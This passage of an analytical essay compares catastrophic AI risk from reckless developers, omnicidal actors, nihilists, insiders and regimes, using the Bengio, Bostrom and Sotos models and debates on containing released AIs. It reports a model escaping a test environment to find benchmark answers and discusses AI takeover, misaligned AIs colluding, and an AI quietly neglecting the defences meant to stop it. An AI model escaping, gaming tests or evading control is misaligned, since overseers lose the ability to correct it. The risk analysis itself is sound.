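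The insiders most likely to want an AI free of human control are believers in AI succession, but a group could also recruit someone who already works at an AI developer, as Aum recruited soldiers. Insider access may already have enabled a biological attack. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax defenses at a US Army laboratory, used anthrax from that laboratory in the letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

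Few people have this kind of access, so omnicidal insiders should be extremely rare. Screening can still miss them, because a person may develop violent wishes years after being hired.

### Do skill and the wish to destroy occur together?

Much of the protection against mass killing may come from the fact that people skilled enough to carry it out have a lot to lose. Amodei writes that someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career. A disturbed loner may have less to lose but usually lacks the skill. Ability and motive, he writes, "may even be negatively correlated". He fears that AI will break this correlation by giving the loner a specialist's ability.

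This changes the earlier rough calculation, in which 10,000 people sincerely wanted everyone dead and one in 100,000 of them could make a serious attempt, for an expected 0.1 attackers. If wanting to kill everyone makes a person ten times less likely to have the skill, the expected number falls to 0.01. If AI then makes one person in 100 capable, regardless of temperament, the number rises to 100. That is a ten-thousandfold increase, compared with a thousandfold if skill and motive had been independent rather than negatively correlated.

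The evidence for a negative correlation is mixed. Amodei himself lists Ivins, Aum and Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs through the post for almost two decades, as counterexamples. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog, in *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), found that engineers were heavily over-represented among Islamist extremists. Education doesn't stop people from becoming terrorists. But most of these people had political aims or expected to live in the world afterwards. A negative correlation is more plausible among people who want everybody dead, though there are too few cases to measure it.

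How much skill AI supplies is also uncertain. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several parts of making a biological weapon. If a beginner had a one-in-a-thousand chance, tripling it would still leave a very poor one, but the same help would be alarming if given to someone already halfway to success. By the time he wrote his essay, Amodei thought that models without safeguards might soon guide someone with a science degree but no training in biology through the whole process.

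He thinks the best objection, which he rarely hears, is that the people who could benefit most from such help may not use it. A biological attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular enemies, and doesn't resemble the military fantasies that attract many violent people. It would also take months of careful work, which would try the patience of most disturbed people even with an AI guiding them.

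Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", since motives change and some terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, have been very patient. His argument is a convincing reason to take precautions but a less convincing forecast, and he himself would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. An AI agent that did the months of planning would weaken this protection, though somebody would still have to handle the materials.

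### What have attackers done with cheap models?

Computer crime offers the best evidence, because attackers there already have capable AI and need no laboratory. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to the spread of hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API is the connection through which other programs use a company's model. In practice, then, attackers can get capable AI either by downloading open models or by illegally renting access to a company's model.

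The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools gave typical attackers no capability they couldn't already have had. AI made them faster and more persistent. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want. This is evidence that AI makes attacks easier, which matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that people with new and more destructive motives have started to take part.

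Some evidence suggests that AI can replace skill as well as save effort. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal in Britain who had used Claude to write and sell ransomware and seemed unable to build the difficult parts without it. Like most criminals, he wanted money, so he still had an interest in computers working well enough for victims to pay.

Open-weight models may also be getting capable enough to cause trouble without being told to. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model, escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Anyone who wants an AI that sometimes exceeds its orders can therefore already download one, although Kimi K3 exceeded its orders only to do well on a test.

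### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the worry about skill and motive in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, and Bostrom thinks this is due more to luck than careful policy, because nobody knows how to un-invent a technology.

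His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make from ordinary materials. Before physicists learned how to release atomic energy, they couldn't have known that it would require rare materials and large factories. If it had required only kitchen equipment, a few people in every country could have destroyed a city, and some of them would have.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will at some point have capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and the world can't reliably solve its largest cooperation problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if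 doing so badly harmed them.

If a technology makes mass destruction easy, even a tiny share of people willing to use it that way can be dangerous. If a billion people could each destroy a city and one in ten million of them wanted to, there would be 100 attackers. Better control of AI would not help, since each attacker's tool would do what its owner intended.

AI may not be such a ball, because the nuclear example assumes that the target has no defense. A city can't defend itself against a bomb built in a kitchen, but defenders have AI too and usually get the better version first. AI would fit the example much better if it made a weapon that nobody could defend against easy to produce, and the most obvious candidate is an engineered disease.

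Bostrom considers four drastic remedies: restricting dangerous technologies, changing people's motives, greatly strengthening global governance, and policing so thoroughly that nearly anyone who started preparing an attack could be stopped. For the last, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that constantly monitors them. He acknowledges that a tyrant could use such a system, and the dictator in the self-interest argument would find it very useful.

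Governments have narrower measures that they haven't yet used. Someone trying to make a pathogen may have to order genetic material, and the companies that sell it could screen their orders. Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, no US federal law required suppliers to screen orders. Screening would work the same way whether the customer had trained, downloaded, rented or stolen their AI.

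## How much of the weakest-link risk could each kind of actor account for?

A reckless developer might adopt a cheap safety measure, while someone who wants everyone dead might use the same measure to make an attack more reliable. So how much cheap safety measures would help depends on which of them is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can measure this because no AI catastrophe has happened, but simple formulas can show which facts the answer depends on.

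### Bengio's formula

Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, proposed one such formula in 2023. He asks readers to put a probability on four statements, all of which assume that society makes no relevant changes to its structure or its rules:

- A: Within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: If A is true, someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
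- C: If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: Even if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then

PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose PA is 0.5, PC is 0.6 and PD is 0.7. These numbers are invented, like all others in these calculations unless a source is named. The table gives the risk for a low and a high value of PB.

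| | PB = 0.2 | PB = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Risk if nobody misuses AI deliberately (PB = 0) | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Risk if nobody creates a dangerous AI carelessly (PC = 0) | 3.0% | 13.5% |

When PB is 0.2, ending deliberate misuse removes 1.2 percentage points of risk and ending carelessness removes 7.2. These add up to 8.4 points, but the total risk is 10.2. The other 1.8 points come from futures in which both misuse and carelessness occur, so preventing only one of them doesn't help. When PB is 0.9, such futures account for 8.1 of the 14.4 points, or more than half of the risk.

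This makes it hard to interpret any division of the risk into shares. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked 135 researchers, of whom 75 replied, to allocate probabilities to five scenarios and an "other" category. A respondent who expected both misuse and accidents would have had to decide which to count as the cause.

B and C also don't correspond neatly to malice and carelessness. A planner who orders an AI to kill everyone belongs under B, but C includes both the developer who gives an AI a survival goal by mistake and someone who does so deliberately because they think the AI deserves freedom.

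The formula also includes only one chance for the defences to fail, even if B and C both happen. If deliberate misuse and a careless accident each had a separate 30% chance of getting past the defences, the first total in the table would rise from 10.2% to 11.5%.

Because nobody knows the four probabilities, Bengio recommends averaging the whole product over a range of plausible values. The result can be higher than the product of the averages. For example, if PB is 0, PC is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1, and the chance of defences failing is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, multiplying the averages gives a risk of 9%. But if careless societies also have bad defences, so that the high values occur together, the risk is 13%.

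He adds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. If everyone with access were equally dangerous, the risk in the first example would fall about 600-fold, to 0.017%. But a restriction would exclude extremists long before it excluded the companies that build the AI, so it would probably reduce PB much more than PC.

### A yearly rate for each kind of actor

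Bengio's formula asks whether anyone will do something dangerous, which hides how many people could. A yearly rate for each kind of actor makes the number explicit:

rate = n × a × d × f

Here n is the number of such actors, and a is the chance that a given actor has access to an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. For an actor with access, d is the yearly chance of using the AI destructively or losing control of it, and f is the chance that everyone else's defences then fail.

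| | n | a | d | f | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnicidal actors | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Reckless developers | 20 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

With these inputs, omnicidal actors account for 11% of the total rate of 0.045. If their chance of access rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, their rate rises to 0.5 and their share to 93%. The two groups' rates are equal when omnicidal actors' chance of access is 0.0008, so this group deserves more attention if more than one in 1,250 of them gets access, compared with the one in 10,000 assumed here.

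These shares add up to 100%, unlike the reductions in Bengio's formula. If catastrophes occur independently and at a constant rate, each kind of actor's share is the chance that an actor of that kind causes the first one.

The next table adds the other actors to the model and assumes f = 0.1 for everyone. In the last column, access is 0.01 for the omnicidal and nihilistic actors and unchanged for the rest.

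| | n | a | d | Share with narrow access | Share with wide access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless developers | 20 | 1 | 0.02 | 82% | 6% |
| Omnicidal actors | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 10% | 78% |
| Violent nihilists | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2% | 16% |
| Insiders who want to free an AI | 200 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 2% | Under 1% |
| Desperate regimes | 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 3% | Under 1% |

Nihilists could matter even if very few of them would act, because there may be so many of them. Insiders have much better access than omnicidal actors or nihilists, but there are few of them, and their access doesn't depend on whether the public can download a model.

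We can estimate the inputs for developers better than those for other actors. We can roughly count the companies able to train a leading model, and by definition they have access to one. Their d is less certain. OpenAI lost control of AI agents at least twice in 2026. But d should count only failures that would be catastrophic if the defences failed, and there has been no clear case of one.

The evidence barely narrows the estimate for omnicidal actors. Aum and the Chicago students both expected to survive, so even the best-known cases may not count towards n. Access is easier to predict because open-weight models have trailed closed ones by months, though that pattern would end if companies stopped releasing their best weights. The value of 0.5 for d is a guess about people nobody has studied. Nobody has tested the defences against an AI capable of killing everyone, so f is a guess for every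 actor.

Suppose we know n, a and d for omnicidal actors only to within a factor of ten in either direction, with 95% confidence. If the errors are independent and lognormal, we know the product only to within a factor of about 54. With the developers' rate fixed at 0.04, the omnicidal share could be anywhere from 0.2% to 87%. So the 11% is an illustration, and the evidence doesn't support a precise share.

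### How long would a civilisation last?

A similar model comes from Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. Sotos, a physician in the California National Guard, wanted to know how long a civilisation survives once many of its members can destroy it, and whether this could explain why astronomers have found no others. If E people or groups each have a yearly chance P of ending civilisation, the chance that it survives for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). When P is small, the median survival time is about

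0.7 / (E × P)

E counts only those who could get through the defences, so better defences lower E. P includes every reason for disaster, from hatred to incompetence. Sotos mentions that the model can also add up groups with different values of E and P, which would make it almost the same as the rate model. The total rate of 0.045 per year implies a median survival time of about 15 years. With wide access, the rate rises to 0.54 per year and the median falls to about 15 months.

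To estimate how large E might become, Sotos counted the names on papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. Nearly 180,000 names appeared on five or more papers. If a discovery made 10,000 people able to end civilisation, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so each year, the chance of disaster within ten years would be 1%. Writing genetics papers is very different from being able to make and spread a pathogen, so the count shows how many people have some relevant training rather than how many are dangerous.

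A more serious problem is the assumption that everyone has the same small chance of destroying civilisation every year. With 3,000 capable biologists and a P of one in a million, the median survival time is 231 years. If instead one biologist in a million is determined to destroy civilisation and the rest never would, there is a 99.7% chance that none of the 3,000 is a destroyer. If 100 of them retire and are replaced each year, the median becomes about 7,000 years. The average biologist is equally dangerous in both cases, but the first assumes that anyone might snap at any time, while the second treats destructive intent as a fixed trait. Real people are probably somewhere in between, since motives can change.

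*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) applies the model to AI by treating a superintelligence as one more entity that could end civilisation. If it were as dangerous as one of the 3,000 biologists, its arrival would shorten the median survival time by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the reduction would be less than seven hours. Sotos also describes a ceiling effect. If humans already have a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a murderous AI can add at most one percentage point. The same effect explains why removing carelessness makes so little difference in Bengio's formula when PB is 0.9.

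Sotos concludes that society should worry first about weapons, especially engineered diseases, and about software that surpasses humans in only a few fields. But his conclusion depends on how dangerous the superintelligence is. He also considers a superintelligence with a 5% yearly chance of ending civilisation, which he compares to 50,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each. If there were only 3,000 such people, the superintelligence would account for about 94% of the risk and cut the median survival time from 231 years to about 13. Sotos replies that 50,000 capable humans are more likely, and will exist sooner, than a murderous AI, but this is a forecast about biology for which his model provides no evidence.

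### Who gets dangerous AI first?

The shares so far assume that everybody starts at the same time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that the developers who spend the most on computing power will probably encounter dangerous capabilities first, such as designing biological weapons or evading human control. As training becomes more efficient, other people can afford the same capabilities.

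Suppose the reckless developers' rate is 0.04 throughout, while the omnicidal rate starts at 0.005 and jumps to 0.5 when access widens. The chance that a reckless developer causes the first catastrophe depends on how long that takes:

| Delay before access widens | Chance that a reckless developer is first |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 9% |
| 5 years | 24% |
| 30 years | 68% |

Open-weight models have recently lagged by close to four months, so short a lag that the developers' head start would have almost no effect on the shares of risk. But developers can use a head start to build defences, and *Increased Compute Efficiency* suggests that the leading ones may be able to make defensive tools with their stronger models. If they reduced f for omnicidal actors from 0.1 to 0.01 before access widened, the omnicidal rate would rise only to 0.05, roughly the same as the developers' own rate.

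They could also make the defences worse. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with one ending in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, worries that the first superintelligent AIs will be misaligned and that people will rely on them to build the defences. Such an AI could work hard on many protective technologies and neglect the few that would stop it. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson replied that a company could ask human experts for their own list of promising projects and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. This would help only if the company's employees were already worried enough to check.

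If a developer's carelessness leaves the world with bad defences and an extremist then gets through them, the catastrophe counts towards the extremist's share of the risk in the rate model. Another method could assign much of it to the developer. The shares also depend on how intent is defined. Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional even if someone meant to kill only part of the population and almost everyone died. In one of their stories, governments are fighting robotics companies, and one company responds to an attack on another by releasing a pathogen and keeping the vaccine as a bargaining chip. Its leaders want to survive and negotiate, so they are closer to desperate rulers than to people who want everyone dead.

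### Are deliberate destroyers negligible or dominant?

The best argument for treating the risk from deliberate destroyers as negligible is that many unlikely things must happen together. Someone must want everyone dead, stay committed, get a powerful AI, make it work, and defeat defenders who probably have a better one. A reckless developer, by contrast, needs no unusual motive and already runs the strongest AI available. Kokotajlo thinks the world may be able to tolerate misaligned AIs as long as the most powerful ones are aligned, which is a reason to focus on the leading developers.

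This argument is persuasive for a contest between AIs but, like the lag of open-weight models, offers little reassurance about engineered diseases.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the opposite case, arguing that technology keeps increasing the number of people one attacker can harm, from perhaps 5 with a rock to 100 with an early bomb and 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. If many people have tools that can cause a catastrophe, one of them may be enough to cause it. The examples don't quite support this, because nuclear weapons enormously increased the damage but very few people could decide to use them. In the rate model, wide access makes destroyers dominate.

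*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives a better argument, because it doesn't require anyone to want extinction. It predicts that developers will solve alignment by making AIs that follow orders, and that more and more people will then have AIs that can improve themselves. Whoever first tells an AI to hide, improve itself and attack will probably win. Decent people hesitate to give that order, so the most vicious person has an advantage. The essay suggests that humanity could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, if only a handful of governments had such AIs, as it has so far survived nine nuclear powers.

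Under Sotos's formula, if each owner has a 0.1% yearly chance of attacking, the median time before the first attack is about 140 years with five owners and 51 days with 5,000.

A reader of the essay objected that if the first attacker wins, the first responsible group to have such an AI could use that advantage to stop others from getting one. The author agreed that the same abilities would make this possible, but replied that it could still be difficult and bloody, and that the worst actor might be the one to do it. They disagree partly about whether well-meaning people would act in time. Neither has much evidence, and it is uncertain whether the first attacker would win.

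The attackers in this argument are also mostly not omnicidal. They want to rule afterwards and need an obedient AI to do it, so the self-interest argument applies to them. If this view is right, hostile people who want a controllable AI could become a bigger problem than the exceptions who don't.

### Which remedies would help against whom?

Better information about the risk can lower d for a reckless developer by correcting its estimate of how much a safety measure would help, but it doesn't discourage someone who wants the catastrophe. Making safety measures easier to implement can also lower a reckless developer's d, but it may raise d for an omnicidal planner who struggles to make an AI obey. Restricting access lowers a for outsiders but not for the leading developers. Stronger defences lower f for everyone.

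The next table shows the total yearly rate after each remedy. Better information and cheaper safety each halve the developers' d, and cheaper safety also raises the omnicidal actors' d from 0.5 to 0.75. Restricting access halves the omnicidal actors' a, and stronger defence halves f for both.

| | Narrow access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.045 | 0.54 |
| Better risk information | 0.025 | 0.52 |
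| Cheaper safety | 0.0275 | 0.77 |
| Restricted access | 0.0425 | 0.29 |
| Stronger defence | 0.0225 | 0.27 |

While few people have access, making safety techniques easier to use reduces the risk by more than a third, even though it also helps some planners. Once many people have access, it increases the total risk. This supports keeping access narrow, but it is a poor reason to withhold safety techniques now, since developers need them first.

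The table also leaves out a benefit of reducing the alignment tax. Kokotajlo expects this tax to set a careful company back by more than three months, which might put its AI too far behind to defend anyone. A smaller tax would let careful developers stay near the front, which would also lower f.

Some terms would be harder to halve than others. Governments can track advanced chips and companies can protect their model weights, but once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them. Some people would also oppose such efforts. Hendrycks and colleagues describe accelerationism as an ideology whose followers want AI development to go as fast as possible and reject limits on its spread. An accelerationist who would never release a dangerous AI could still increase the risk by making it easier for other people to get one.

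Stronger defence has the widest effect of anything on the list. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if we could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, we would be protected from misaligned AI, hostile users, rogue states and companies trying to take over. Even open-source AI would no longer threaten human existence. However, defence this strong may be impossible.

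### Could well-controlled AIs contain a few released ones?

If the self-interest argument is right about most people, most powerful AIs will be under somebody's control. Karnofsky hopes that these AIs could detect and counter the few that aren't. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a similar case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover farmland with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install air filters and sensors in our buildings.

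Buterin's best example is disease. He estimates that cleaner air could reduce the spread of an airborne infection fourfold, telling people immediately when they are infected could reduce it another threefold, and strengthening the immune system could reduce it by a further factor of 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that number down to one or fewer and stop the outbreak from growing. But he gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined effect, and with a factor of 10 measles would still spread. An engineered disease might also spread more easily than measles.

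Buterin thinks imperfect defences can be enough, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail would deter a powerful AI from attacking at all. This works against an AI with something to lose, and would work against a dictator, but not against an omnicidal actor who expects to die and would see killing half of humanity as progress. Defences against such people have to stop the attack.

He prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it's available, but points out that we deal with murder by catching murderers because we can't make everyone impossible to kill. The same may be true of released AIs.

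Buterin says that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. Bengio accepts that a large and diverse set of safe AIs would help against a rogue one of similar intelligence, but he worries most about a sudden discovery that makes one AI much more capable than the rest. So they agree that containment requires defenders to be close to the front, though Buterin sees this as a reason to spread the technology and Bengio wants to limit access to any superhuman AI that isn't demonstrably safe. An extremist who released an open-weight model would usually be behind the defenders, but a reckless developer that lost control of the world's best AI would be ahead of them.

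People also disagree about how small the gap needs to be. Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose. Davidson thinks a six-month gap could be fine, because an AI takeover might need years of work on factories and other infrastructure.

Even if most AIs are under control today, they might not stay that way. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, suggested that several misaligned AIs could cooperate against humanity and divide what they won. Davidson answered that any one of them might get a better deal by exposing the others to humans, who can make binding legal promises. But if the defenders' AIs share training methods and data, they may also share a flaw, and a thousand of them would then be little better than one.

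*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* identifies a different weakness, which is that defenders must hold every field, such as biology or hacking, if winning in one is enough for a takeover. They can put several imperfect layers of protection in each field. Suppose there are five such fields, each with three layers of defence, and each layer independently fails 20% of the time. An attacker gets through all three layers in a given field 0.8% of the time, and in at least one field about 4% of the time. The defenders therefore contain a single released AI about 96% of the time. If five AIs are released, they contain all of them about 82% of the time, but if 100 are released, only about 2% of the time. So relying on containment could make sense if releases were rare, but not if anyone could release a dangerous AI.

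Defenders also have to obey the law, while a released AI can steal money and computing power. A company can't normally break into someone else's computers to shut down an AI, especially one that hasn't yet committed a crime. But defenders can work openly, hire people and ask governments for help.

A developer that loses control of its AI by accident will usually help others contain it, because the developer wants it back. Someone who released an AI on purpose might hide the evidence and resist every attempt to stop it, so the same AI could be harder to contain after a deliberate release.

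Defenders may not know which of these has happened. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they had to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response. If a government mistook an accidental escape for an attack by a rival state, its response could be more dangerous than the AI.

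If ordinary defences failed, the remaining options would be drastic. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation examined three ways for the United States to fight a rogue AI that had spread around the world: using specialised AI against it, shutting down the global internet, or disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. All three might fail, and all could do serious damage, some of which an omnicidal actor might consider a partial success.
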